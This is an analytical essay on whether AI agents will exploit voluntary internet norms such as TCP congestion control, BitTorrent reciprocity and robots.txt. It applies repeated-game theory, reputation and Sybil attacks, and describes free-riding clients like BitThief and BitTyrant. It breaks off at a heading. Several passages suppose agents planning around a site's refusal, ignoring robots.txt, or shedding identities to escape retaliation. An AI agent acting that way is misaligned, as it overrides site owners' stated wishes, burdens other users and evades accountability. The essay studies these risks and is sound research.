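# Will AI Agents Exploit the Voluntary Norms That Internet Protocols Rely On?

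## Which internet protocols depend on voluntary good behaviour?

An internet protocol is a shared set of rules that lets programs written by different people exchange data. Some protocols work well only while most participants do something that the software does not force them to do. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, relies on senders to slow down when the network is full. BitTorrent, which lets people who want the same file fetch pieces of it from one another, relies on users to upload. The Robots Exclusion Protocol, better known by its file name robots.txt, lets a website's owner list the paths that automated visitors should leave alone. It relies on the operators of crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk) to have them read the file and skip those paths. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of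 actions to reach a goal. That goal rarely includes the health of the shared system, so it is an open question whether agents will do the same.

### What a protocol fixes and what it leaves open

A protocol has to fix the form of messages, because programs that use different forms cannot communicate. BitTorrent fixes it down to the byte. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) requires every connection to open with the number nineteen, the words "BitTorrent protocol", eight reserved bytes and a 20-byte fingerprint of the download. If the two sides send different fingerprints, they cut the connection. Each later message carries a code for its type, such as "unchoke", which one side sends to allow the other to download.

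BitTorrent's message format does not determine which peers (other participants' computers) a program must unchoke, or allow to download from it. Cohen describes the method in use at the time and says that a good method "should", among other things, reciprocate to peers that let the program download. A program that never unchokes anyone still sends valid BitTorrent messages. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues found that the protocol leaves many such settings to each program's developer, and that users can override the defaults.

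*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) explains that the standards for TCP cover both the information that computers exchange and any mechanism critical to performance, such as the cut in sending speed that follows a lost packet. But the sender's own machine makes that cut, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, does not control what people install. The IETF's draft guidelines, *New CC Algorithms* (2024), cite CUBIC and BBR, two methods of setting the sending speed that their developers deployed without waiting for a published standard.

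The gap between wording and force is even wider for robots.txt. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 IETF standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, specifies where the file must sit, how to write a rule and which rule wins when two conflict. It says that a crawler "MUST" follow the rules it can parse, but it also describes them as rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". The "MUST" defines what counts as conforming to the standard. A web server with no other protection will send a page that robots.txt disallows to any program that requests it, which is why the standard advises owners who need real control to use something like password authentication.

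### Three kinds of norm

BitTorrent relies on a reciprocity norm, the expectation that whoever takes from a shared system also gives something back, without a rule that forces it. Its advantage over an ordinary download, Cohen explains, is that downloaders upload to each other, so the original source can serve very large numbers of them with only a modest increase in load. If they all stopped uploading, the source would carry the whole load again. Feldman and Chuang, in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, call voluntary sharing the fundamental premise of peer-to-peer networks and see an inherent tension between it and individual rationality.

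The web also has a norm of reciprocity that isn't written into any protocol. Website owners let search engines copy their pages, and search engines send them visitors in return. Most owners never signed an agreement to make this exchange.

TCP depends on senders voluntarily taking less than the protocol technically allows, for the sake of other users. A sender that slows down during congestion gives up speed so that everyone else on the link gains a little, and it gets nothing directly from them in return. Floyd considers this restraint critical to the stability of the internet.

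Robots.txt relies on crawler operators to respect a site owner's stated preference. The owner lists the paths that crawlers should avoid and need not give a reason. Operators get nothing in exchange for skipping them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, calls the file "a request, not a lock" and quotes the original 1994 text, which described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody".

These differences affect how the injured party can respond. A BitTorrent peer can detect which partners send nothing and stop uploading to them. A website owner can refuse to serve a crawler if they can recognise it. A TCP sender on a congested link usually cannot identify whose traffic is slowing its own, let alone penalise them.

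### Defection, free riding and strategic clients

Participants cooperate when they accept the burden a norm places on them, and defect when they benefit from the norm without accepting that burden. Free riding, a common form of defection, is using a shared resource while contributing little or nothing to it. It was widespread long before AI agents existed. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) cites a study of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, in which 70% of the participating computers seemed to free ride.

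Free riders differ in how much effort they will make. Ganga (2010), in *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System*, separates "die-hard" free riders, who are willing to subvert a network's protocol, from lazy ones. Die-hard free riders need better tools, such as a strategic client, which is software that follows a protocol correctly but chooses its actions to benefit its own user at others' expense. Piatek and colleagues built one for BitTorrent, called BitTyrant, which chooses its partners and upload rates to get the most download per unit of upload. With TCP, a program can gain an advantage without even changing how each connection behaves. Floyd points out that some web browsers gained speed by opening several connections to the same place at once.

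Seen from outside, a strategic client can look just like a broken program or an attack. Suppose that a TCP sender fails to slow down. Its programmer may have made a mistake, a vendor may want to advertise a "faster TCP", or somebody may be trying to jam the link. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, sort participants by how they respond to costs and benefits:

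- Altruistic participants follow the suggested protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay.
- Rational participants deviate if and only if this raises their net benefit, after counting costs such as bandwidth, computation and the threat of a fine.
- Byzantine participants may deviate in any way and for any reason. They may be broken or misconfigured, or they may place a value on harm to the system or its users.

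A strategic client belongs with the rational participants. Aiyer and colleagues group faulty programs and vandals together as Byzantine because a designer cannot count on incentives to correct either. The backup service they built on this model tolerates any number of rational participants, but only if fewer than a third of all participants are Byzantine. Shneidman and Parkes instead separate faulty computers, which do not strategise, from "anti-social" ones, which will accept a loss to hurt others.

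Nielson, Crosby and Wallach (2005) count selfish behaviour as an attack whenever it violates a system's policy. That label is reasonable for a security engineer who has to stop the behaviour, but it obscures the fact that selfishness and sabotage need different remedies. A strategic client should stop defecting if doing so leaves it worse off, while somebody who values the damage may accept the loss and continue.

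Shneidman and Parkes suggest two reasons why these systems work even when users could gain by defecting. Some users may enjoy providing a common good, and others may cooperate by default because they download an obedient program instead of writing or finding one that serves them better. Aiyer and colleagues similarly assume that a rational participant follows the protocol when deviating would bring no extra benefit, since deviating takes some effort. An AI agent that can write and run code greatly reduces that effort. Cooperation that depends on people's reluctance to modify their software is therefore more vulnerable to AI agents than cooperation that depends on a partner's ability to retaliate.

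### Two games that describe the problem

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to show how two parties who each pursue their own goal can both end up worse off. For example, two BitTorrent peers, A and B, might each hold pieces the other needs. Each can upload (cooperate) or only download (defect). Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 (reward for both) | 0, 5 (sucker for A, temptation for B) |
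| **A defects** | 5, 0 (temptation for A, sucker for B) | 1, 1 (punishment for both) |

The numbers are conventional values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod favoured, and they don't measure real bandwidth. *Reciprocal and Extortive Strategies* (2018) gives the two conditions they satisfy, where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs. The first is T > R > P > S. The second is 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), which means the two peers cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

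If B uploads, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B does not upload, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 when each could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires only that each player knows its own payoffs. A program that maximises its own download speed therefore needs neither malice nor a theory about the other side to defect. This result holds for a single round, but repeated interaction can change it.

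In the public goods game, each of *n* players either keeps a sum of money or puts it into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by *m* and divides it equally among all *n* players, whether or not they contributed. When *m* is greater than 1 but less than *n*, each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do, but they all earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

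Slowing down under TCP resembles this second game, because everyone on the link shares the benefit. Robots.txt fits neither game well, because a crawler's operator can gain by taking a page against the owner's wishes, and the protocol gives the owner no way to respond. The owner has to act outside the protocol, for example by blocking the crawler, going to court or taking the page down.

### Three kinds of AI system

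Bulk crawlers collect pages for a search index or for AI training. A site owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from an entire host with a two-line entry in robots.txt, as Rijo describes. Engineers at the company, not a language model, decide whether such a crawler obeys.

A user-triggered fetcher is a program that fetches a page because a person using an AI product asked for something, such as a summary of an article. In the robots.txt standard, Koster and colleagues describe crawlers as automated clients and give the browser as an example of a client that displays a page. A fetcher resembles both, since it runs automatically but serves one person's request. The standard's wording therefore leaves room for argument about whether robots.txt applies to fetchers.

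Autonomous agents go further because the model itself selects the steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop allows an agent to try another strategy when one fails. If a page refuses access, the agent can plan around the refusal, and its next step may be one that neither the developer nor the user specified.

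Such agents already work on the open web. Reid and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, whose users have had agents check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems. They also warn that, without a shared system of identity, an agent can defect and then return claiming to be a different agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 people for whom its more than 1.5 million agents acted. Peers and websites that punish defectors by keeping records of them would have trouble with so many agents that can change identity.

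The categories can overlap within one task. An agent may call a fetcher to read a single page, or write a small crawler to collect thousands.

### What would count as evidence

People broke these norms before AI systems did. Shneidman and Parkes recount how users of SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers' processing power, modified the software to exaggerate how much work they had done, so that they would rank higher on a leader board. A "yes" therefore needs evidence that agents add something to what people already do, not just that they sometimes break the norms too.

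The most direct evidence would come from giving an agent an ordinary task, no instruction to cheat, and a real choice between cooperating and a more profitable defection. If it regularly chose to defect, that would be evidence for "yes". Measurements on the live internet would also count if AI traffic broke a norm more often than other automated traffic did under similar conditions, and other users had slower downloads or larger server bills as a result. An experiment in which a program discovers an exploit during training is weaker evidence, because it shows that the program can find the exploit but not whether agents in everyday use would choose it.

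The best evidence that AI agents won't exploit voluntary norms would be agents that follow a norm even when they would benefit from breaking it and nobody would notice. If agents try to break the norm but gain nothing, the norm has become enforceable, meaning that breaking it is technically prevented or reliably does the agent more harm than good. That would be good for the protocol, but designers could learn little from it about how the same agents behave where no such protection exists.

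Some breaches are not evidence either way about whether AI agents will exploit voluntary norms. If a company configures its crawler to ignore robots.txt, the breach is evidence about the company. If an agent floods a server because of a faulty retry loop, that is a malfunction. Where the cause is unclear, researchers can increase the penalty for breaches until they no longer benefit the client. A strategic client should then change its behaviour, while a faulty program will carry on as before.

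## When does cooperation hold without anyone enforcing it?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. If they expect to meet again, each can respond to the other's last move, so a player who defects now risks losing the other's cooperation later. Game theory gives fairly precise conditions under which players in such a repeated game will cooperate even if they care only about their own payoffs. Internet protocols meet those conditions to very different degrees.

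### How much the future has to matter

A player's discount factor, δ, is the value it places on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance that there will be a next round. Two BitTorrent peers with a 90% chance of continuing after each exchange have a δ of 0.9 and can expect 1/(1 − δ) = 10 exchanges in all.

Suppose that B retaliates permanently, which means that B cooperates until A defects and then defects for ever. With the payoffs from the previous section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), A has two options:

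- Cooperating brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total.
- Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, so A can defect once, accept the sucker's payoff for one round and restore cooperation. A earns 5 + 0δ over those two rounds, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both, so cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. Defecting in every round gives A the same payoffs as under permanent retaliation, so cooperating is at least as good as that when δ ≥ 0.5. A therefore has no reason to defect in either way if δ is at least 2/3.

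These thresholds are low, corresponding to two expected exchanges under permanent retaliation and three under tit-for-tat. But they depend heavily on the temptation payoff, T. If T were 5.9, which the definition of the game still allows, the tit-for-tat threshold would be about 0.97, or thirty expected exchanges.

The players must also not know which round is the last. As Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a player has no reason to cooperate in a known final round, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A BitTorrent user who has just received the last piece of a file is in a final round, since the other peers can no longer slow that download.

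A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everybody already defects, a lone cooperator does worse than the rest. Axelrod calculated that, with these payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a small group using tit-for-tat can establish itself among permanent defectors if 5% of its members' interactions are with one another.

### Tit-for-tat's record and what it requires

Axelrod tested strategies by inviting people to submit programs that would play the repeated game against one another. His first tournament drew 14 entries, and tit-for-tat, the simplest, won. The second drew 62 entries from six countries, many from people who had read about the first result. Tit-for-tat won again by getting other programs to cooperate, although it can never outscore its opponent within a match.

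Tit-for-tat has a good but imperfect record. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant of it won 31%. But they also found that the original field of entries was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong.

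The tournament's rules favoured cooperation too. Each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.997, and matches averaged 151 moves. Axelrod's results are therefore weak evidence about programs that meet once or twice.

Axelrod argues that cooperation of this kind requires players to recognise each other from earlier meetings and remember what happened in them. It also helps to be sure what the other player did. Axelrod's example is the ban on nuclear tests, which governments long could not agree on because they had trouble telling explosions from earthquakes. If two players use tit-for-tat and one move goes wrong, they take turns exploiting each other, and their average score drops from 3 a round to 2.5. Axelrod suggests returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" so that such feuds die down.

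Axelrod also suggests breaking a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side gains much from cheating on any one step. BitTorrent does this by dividing a file into pieces. A peer that uploads one piece and gets nothing back has lost very little.

### When a partner may not notice

So far B has always known when A defected. Suppose instead that B notices each defection with probability *q* and then retaliates permanently. By defecting once, A gains T − R = 2. If B notices, A loses R − P = 2 in every later round, which at a δ of 0.9 is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. Defection stops paying when 18*q* reaches 2, so *q* must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

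| Discount factor | Expected exchanges | Chance of detection at which defection stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

Partners who expect a long relationship can therefore cooperate even if most cheating goes unseen. But if B retaliates permanently, wrongly suspecting A even once ends the partnership, and a peer on a poor connection can look just like one that refuses to upload. The problem is worse in a group. Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that if everyone responds to anyone's first defection by defecting for ever, one accidental defection ends all cooperation.

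Milder retaliation avoids that, but it needs much better detection. Under tit-for-tat, if A defects once and then makes amends, being noticed by B means losing only 3 in the next round, a loss worth 2.7 now. To offset the gain of 2 from defecting, the chance of detection must be at least 2/2.7, or about 0.74.

Tit-for-tat depends on knowing who defected, and in some systems the victim cannot tell. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Gnutella, where a peer that has a file can ignore a request for it without the person searching knowing who refused. Interests may also fail to match, as when A wants something from B, B from C, and C from A. All three would gain if each provided what was asked of it, but none could return a favour directly.

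Feldman and colleagues designed a strategy that counts only the help a peer has given and received. A peer using it helps another with a probability that depends on how generous the other has been compared with itself. In simulations where each peer remembered only its own dealings, a population of 60 reached a cooperation score of 3.7 out of 6, but a population of 120 fell to 0.5 because the same peers met too rarely. Sharing records among all peers solved the problem, even when up to about 10% of the population left after every round.

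However, shared records let defectors lie for one another. When simulated defectors falsely claimed that their accomplices had given them generous help, cooperative peers believed them, and cooperation collapsed at every population size. Feldman and colleagues addressed this by having each peer trust a report only to the extent that a chain of real service connected that peer to the one reporting. Defectors who had helped nobody outside their group then gained nothing by praising one another.

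### When a new name costs nothing

A record of past behaviour deters only players who keep the name attached to it. Friedman and Resnick study a large population in which people meet at random, play one round of a prisoner's dilemma and can see the history of each other's current name. With permanent names, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and punish only those who have just defected. This fails if new names are free, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

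Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In Friedman and Resnick's version, a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to defect in return. Anyone who abandons a name in good standing has to go through this again. Ordinary trade has milder versions of the practice. For example, an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once.

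Honest newcomers have to give something up to established players, just as returning cheats do. Friedman and Resnick measure the resulting loss as a share of what full cooperation would bring. If a fraction α of the players leaves each period and the same number arrives, the loss is α/(2 − α), or about 5% when α is 0.1. They prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do noticeably better. Established players must always be better off than newcomers, or players would gain by defecting and returning as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take something from newcomers.

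Feldman and colleagues tested similar policies towards strangers in their simulations, with defectors who changed identity after every transaction. Always helping strangers failed completely. Always refusing them worked when peers shared their records, but not when each peer had only its own, because no two honest peers could ever begin cooperating. The best policy they found was to help strangers about as readily as recent strangers had helped others. In a separate analysis, *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (2004), Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that penalising all newcomers does serious harm only when turnover is high.

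An entry fee makes the dues explicit. Suppose that each new name costs *F*, that everyone trusts newcomers, and that δ is again 0.9. Both an honest player and a cheat pay for their first name, so that payment does not affect the comparison. The honest player gets 3 in every round. The cheat, who defects under a new name each time, gets 5 in the first round and 5 − *F* in every later one. Cheating has no advantage over honesty when δ*F* is at least T − R, which is 2 here, so the fee must be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2.

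The fee of 2.2 takes about 7% of the 30 that an honest newcomer would otherwise earn over the expected ten rounds, but about three quarters of the 3 they would earn from a single exchange. It also fails to deter some defectors. A player who defects once and never returns keeps 5 − 2.2 = 2.8, while an honest visitor who stays for one exchange keeps only 0.8.

Fees also affect rich and poor differently. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players to whom money matters a hundredth as much as it does to poor ones. With the numbers used here, the fee would have to rise to about 222 to deter the wealthy, and no poor player would pay that to join a system worth 30. Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the identifier without seeing it, as one might sign a sealed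 envelope with carbon paper inside. Others can then hold the user to a single name without learning who the user is.

### One party posing as many

A cheat can change names to escape its past, and it can also use many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) calls this a Sybil attack. It defeats any safeguard that treats each name as a separate participant, such as storing copies of a file with several independent peers or asking several of them for a reference. A system like the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues needs fewer than a third of its participants to be Byzantine. If 95 honest participants share it with five attackers who each present ten identities, the attackers hold 50 of the 145 identities, which is more than a third.

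One defence makes every identity prove that it has a computer behind it, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation. Douceur shows why this offers little protection. An attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test a hundred times. If the tests don't all happen at once, an attacker can use one machine to pass them one after another and collect any number of identities. Having existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because attackers who control enough identities to supply the required vouchers can approve any number of others.

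Douceur concludes that in a large system only a central authority can reliably establish that two names belong to two different parties. That authority may be easy to overlook. For example, some systems identify computers by their internet addresses, and so depend on the organisations that allocate them.

### How three protocols compare

Cooperation is easiest to sustain without an enforcer when the parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other, notice defections and can retaliate. BitTorrent fits these conditions much more closely than TCP or web crawling does.

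| | BitTorrent | TCP | Web crawling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated contact** | Many exchanges during one download, few after it | Senders share a link by chance, often briefly | Large crawlers return, others may come once |
| **Recognisable parties** | Yes, while the connection lasts | Rarely | Only if the crawler gives its true name or uses a known address |
| **Visible defection** | Mostly: the partner sees how much it receives | No: a lost packet does not show who sent too fast | Partly: server logs show which pages a visitor took but not their later use |
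| **Power to retaliate** | Yes: stop uploading | Almost none for other senders | The site can block a crawler it recognises |

BitTorrent's advantage comes partly from its users wanting the same thing. *Systems-Compatible Incentives* (Levin, 2010) distinguishes systems in which both sides want what the other has from those in which only one side does. Two peers downloading the same file can each hurt the other by withholding pieces. Good detection and quick retaliation limit what a client can take from any one partner, but BitTorrent is still vulnerable to selfish clients such as BitTyrant.

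Retaliation makes no sense between TCP senders, because a sender who speeds up in response to another sender taking more than its share slows everyone on the link, including those who held back. Levin notes that decentralised systems such as TCP also have no "police force". The threat of retaliation in a repeated game therefore cannot explain why senders slow down, but people's reluctance to change their software may.

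Web crawling falls between the two. A website owner can keep logs and block a crawler, but the threat of blocking may be weak. When a search engine sends visitors to a site, both sides lose if they stop cooperating. A crawler that collects training text may offer the owner nothing. If it takes pages from millions of sites, being blocked by one barely affects its operator, even if the crawler would have returned often.

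### What AI agents change

To apply this theory to AI agents, we first have to decide who the player is. An agent that opens a website, finds a price and shuts down may never return. In that case its δ is close to 0, and no threat of retaliation can give it a reason to hold back. But the company that runs the agent may send thousands of others to the same site tomorrow. If the site's owner can recognise them as that company's agents and refuse them all, the company's δ is close to 1.

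One good reason to expect trouble is that agents can easily write selfish software. This may matter less for a popular protocol, because even before agents, one programmer could write a selfish client and give it to everybody else. It matters more for the many small services and unwritten customs that nobody previously found worth the effort of exploiting, because an agent could write a program for a single task and delete it afterwards.

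Agents also weaken the usual barriers to creating a new identity. Many of these barriers rely on time and tedium, such as a long registration form or a waiting period, which an agent can bear with little burden on its principal, the person or company it acts for. Like Friedman and Resnick's wealthy players, agents may be undeterred by barriers that already put off honest people. Tests of computing power are no better, since a firm with a data centre can pass them far more often than a household with one laptop.

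By contrast, a few large vendors run most of the agents that people use. These companies keep logs, have business customers and can change the behaviour of every agent they host with one update. With the payoffs used here, a vendor with a δ of 0.99 would lose by defecting if each breach had even a 1% chance of leading to permanent exclusion. A vendor has more to lose when a breach becomes public. Axelrod observes that a player's choice also affects what any third parties watching will expect from that player later. A website owner who reads that a vendor's agents ignored another site's wishes can block those agents before they visit.

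A vendor could vouch that a thousand visits came from a thousand different customers, acting as the authority that Douceur found missing. One way to do this is to give web visitors signed identities.

This argument is weaker when an agent is hard to link to its vendor. If a person runs an agent on their own computer, the model's provider may have a record of what it did, but the website's operator, who has the grievance, sees only a home internet address. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own hardware may leave no record with any vendor.

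A reputation for restraint is not always an advantage, either. Customers may prefer an agent that gets a page despite the owner's refusal over one that respects the refusal. Axelrod argues that the most profitable reputation is that of a bully, who takes as much as the other side will bear and never tolerates a defection in return. Building that reputation is usually hard because others fight back. It would be easier for a vendor whose agents bring a small site a large share of its customers, because the owner could not afford to block them.

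If reputation restrains agents, the same model should behave better when it runs under its vendor's name than when it runs anonymously. If it behaves equally well in both cases, something other than the threat of retaliation must be restraining it, such as its training or instructions.

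## What did selfish BitTorrent clients achieve?

BitTorrent comes closer than TCP or web crawling to the conditions under which selfish parties cooperate, so selfish BitTorrent clients are a good test of how well those conditions protect a real protocol. Earlier file-sharing networks had little protection against free riding. Adar and Huberman found in 2000 that 70% of Gnutella users were free riding. A later study, cited in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* by Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, found that the share had risen to 85%. Some networks tried to reward sharing, but Piatek and colleagues recount that Kazaa users could fake their way to priority and that MojoNation's internal currency proved cumbersome.

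### How BitTorrent rewards uploading

BitTorrent has no central authority that allocates bandwidth. In the design that Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes, each peer tries to maximise its own download rate, and uploading is the way to do so. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software cuts the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and lists a fingerprint of each piece so that downloaders can check what they receive.
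2. A downloader's client asks a server called a tracker for a random list of peers in the same swarm, which is the group of computers sharing that file. It connects to them, and they tell one another which pieces they have.
3. The client usually requests the pieces that the fewest of its neighbours hold, so that it soon has something the others want.
4. Every ten seconds it ranks its neighbours by how fast they have sent it data over the last 20 seconds or so. It unchokes the fastest (lets them download), by default four at a time.
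5. It divides its upload bandwidth about equally among the peers it has unchoked.
6. It also keeps one peer unchoked regardless of speed, and picks a different one every 30 seconds.

Cohen calls the last step optimistic unchoking and compares it to tit-for-tat's cooperative first move. It lets newcomers with nothing to offer get their first pieces and lets established peers find faster partners. The 30 seconds give the other peer time to start uploading in return and reach full speed.

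Selfish clients can exploit three features of this design. First, optimistic unchoking gives data to peers that have sent nothing. Second, seeds, which have the whole file and keep uploading, also give data to such peers, because seeds download nothing and so can't rank peers by what they send. Third, a client ranks its partners by how much they send but does not upload to them in proportion, so the fourth-ranked partner gets the same share of bandwidth as the first. For this reason, *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) treats the exchange as an auction instead of tit-for-tat.

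### Downloading without uploading

BitThief, a client built at ETH Zurich, never uploads any real data. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher et al., 2006) showed that it could still download entire files, and that simple tricks were enough for high download rates even in swarms without seeds. Its main trick is to keep asking the tracker for more peers, because each one may "optimistically unchoke" it, which means sending it data without having received any in return.

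Sirivianos and colleagues tested nearly the same trick, which they call the large view exploit, on a larger scale. BitThief's inventors had run their private experiment with only four downloaders and a seed, and BitThief also differed from ordinary clients in other ways because they had written it from scratch. Sirivianos and colleagues changed only what the exploit required in an existing client. Their version uploads nothing, contacts the tracker every 15 seconds as if it had just arrived, and connects to every peer it finds. After about 150 seconds it had discovered some 250 peers, while ordinary clients connected to 50 at most.

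They ran it on PlanetLab, a network of computers around the world that researchers share for experiments. About 300 downloaders fetched a 12 MB file from one initial seed, with everyone limited to 30 KB/s in each direction. Ordinary clients stayed on as seeds after they finished.

| Share of free riders | Free riders' average time | Ordinary clients' average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 s |
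| 10% | 823 s | 872 s |
| 40% | 1,299 s | 1,290 s |
| 60% | 1,720 s | 1,581 s |

When 10% of peers are free riders, a free rider finishes about 6% sooner than an ordinary client and uploads nothing. At 40% the two are equally fast, and at 60% free riders take about 9% longer, because fewer peers are left to give them optimistic unchokes while ordinary clients find one another and trade. People may still free ride even when it doesn't speed up their downloads. Sirivianos and colleagues point out that some users may value their upload bandwidth more than a slightly faster download, for instance if their internet provider limits outgoing traffic.

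Downloads get slower for everyone as free riding spreads. With 60% free riders, even the ordinary clients take more than twice as long as when everybody uploads. If all 300 downloaders free rode and the seed also uploaded at 30 KB/s, it would need about 33 hours to send them all a copy, compared with 12 minutes when they all cooperate.

On the public internet, the free-riding client beat an ordinary one in 12 of 15 swarms, although Sirivianos and colleagues ran each comparison only once. It lost in three small swarms of about 50 to 75 peers, where the usual list of 50 peers already covered most of the swarm. It won in another small swarm that had about 31 seeds, probably because it found all of them.

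Free riders could easily change identity, but they had no reason to, because it did not speed up their downloads. In one version of the exploit, a free rider disconnected from each peer that had stopped serving it, then reconnected so that the peer would forget their history. With 10% free riders, this raised their average download time from 823 to 852 seconds, and that of ordinary clients from 872 to 903. Sirivianos and colleagues believe that the returning free riders took up optimistic unchokes that cooperative peers needed to find one another, which slowed the whole swarm.

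Other early exploits did less damage. Liogkas, Nelson and colleagues tried three in *Exploiting BitTorrent For Fun (But Not Profit)* and found that selfish peers sometimes got more bandwidth, while honest peers lost only a little. The exploits included downloading only from seeds and sending garbage instead of real data. Piatek and colleagues think such tricks have straightforward fixes.

### BitTyrant

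Unlike BitThief, BitTyrant uploads, but it tries to send each partner only as much as is needed to get data in return. The survey behind its design covered 301,595 internet addresses in 160 countries over two days in April 2006. It found that ordinary clients that sent data to the measuring client at about 250 KB/s were downloading at only about 150 KB/s in total, so they were uploading more than they got back. Piatek and colleagues compare this to a progressive tax, because peers that contribute more get faster downloads, but not proportionally faster.

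Two kinds of upload earned peers nothing in return. Very slow peers almost never ranked high enough for anybody to reciprocate, so they could have stopped uploading and still received optimistic unchokes. Fast peers uploaded much more than they needed to stay high enough in the ranking. They could also take a long time to find equally fast partners. According to the model, a peer able to upload 6,400 KB/s would transfer more than 4 GB before finding enough of them.

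#### Why a connection at 15 KB/s is nearly as good as one at 100

Suppose that a client sends data to a peer with *a* places for its fastest uploaders. The client gets a place unless all *a* rivals send faster than it does. If *S* is the share of possible rivals that send more slowly, the chance of getting a place is:

1 − (1 − *S*)^*a*

The table applies this formula to a peer with four places. The shares of slower rivals are invented to show how it works.

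| Client's upload to the peer | Share of rivals that are slower | Chance that the peer reciprocates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 15 KB/s | 70% | 99.2% |
| 10 KB/s | 20% | 59.0% |

The client only has to send faster than the slowest of four rivals, and when most of them send less than 15 KB/s, a client sending at 15 KB/s almost always does. Using the real distribution of speeds, Piatek and colleagues calculated that cutting a connection from 100 to 15 KB/s lowers the chance of reciprocation by only 1%. That frees 85 KB/s, enough to send 15 KB/s to five more peers. Going from 15 to 10 KB/s lowers the chance by about 40%, because many rivals send at speeds between the two.

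#### How BitTyrant chooses its partners

For each peer, BitTyrant estimates the upload rate needed to make that peer reciprocate and the download rate the peer gives in return. Every ten seconds it ranks the peers by download received per unit uploaded and uploads to them in that order until its upload capacity runs out. If a peer reciprocates for three rounds, BitTyrant cuts its upload rate to that peer by 10%. If a peer does not reciprocate after BitTyrant uploads to it, BitTyrant raises the rate by 20%.

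Take a BitTyrant client that can upload 30 KB/s and has three neighbours:

| Peer | Upload needed | Download in return | Download per unit uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 KB/s | 30 KB/s | 3 |
| B | 15 KB/s | 30 KB/s | 2 |
| C | 6 KB/s | 6 KB/s | 1 |

An ordinary client that unchoked all three would send each of them 10 KB/s. That is too little for B to reciprocate, so the client would receive 36 KB/s, all of it from A and C. BitTyrant unchokes A and B first, sending them a total of 25 KB/s and receiving 60 KB/s. It leaves out C because adding it would raise the total upload to 31 KB/s, which exceeds BitTyrant's capacity.

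After three successful rounds, BitTyrant cuts its upload rate to 9 KB/s for A and 13.5 KB/s for B. That leaves 7.5 KB/s, enough to add C. If both A and B still reciprocate, BitTyrant's download rate rises to 66 KB/s. But if B reciprocates only at 15 KB/s or more, B stops sending and the download rate drops to 36 KB/s until BitTyrant raises B's rate to 16.2 KB/s, which leaves too little capacity for C. BitTyrant can find the lowest rate a peer will accept only by going below it, so the search itself sometimes slows its downloads.

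Like BitThief, BitTyrant asks for as many peers as the tracker will give it. The extra connections raised its overhead from 0.9% to 1.9% of the data it received.

#### What one BitTyrant client gained

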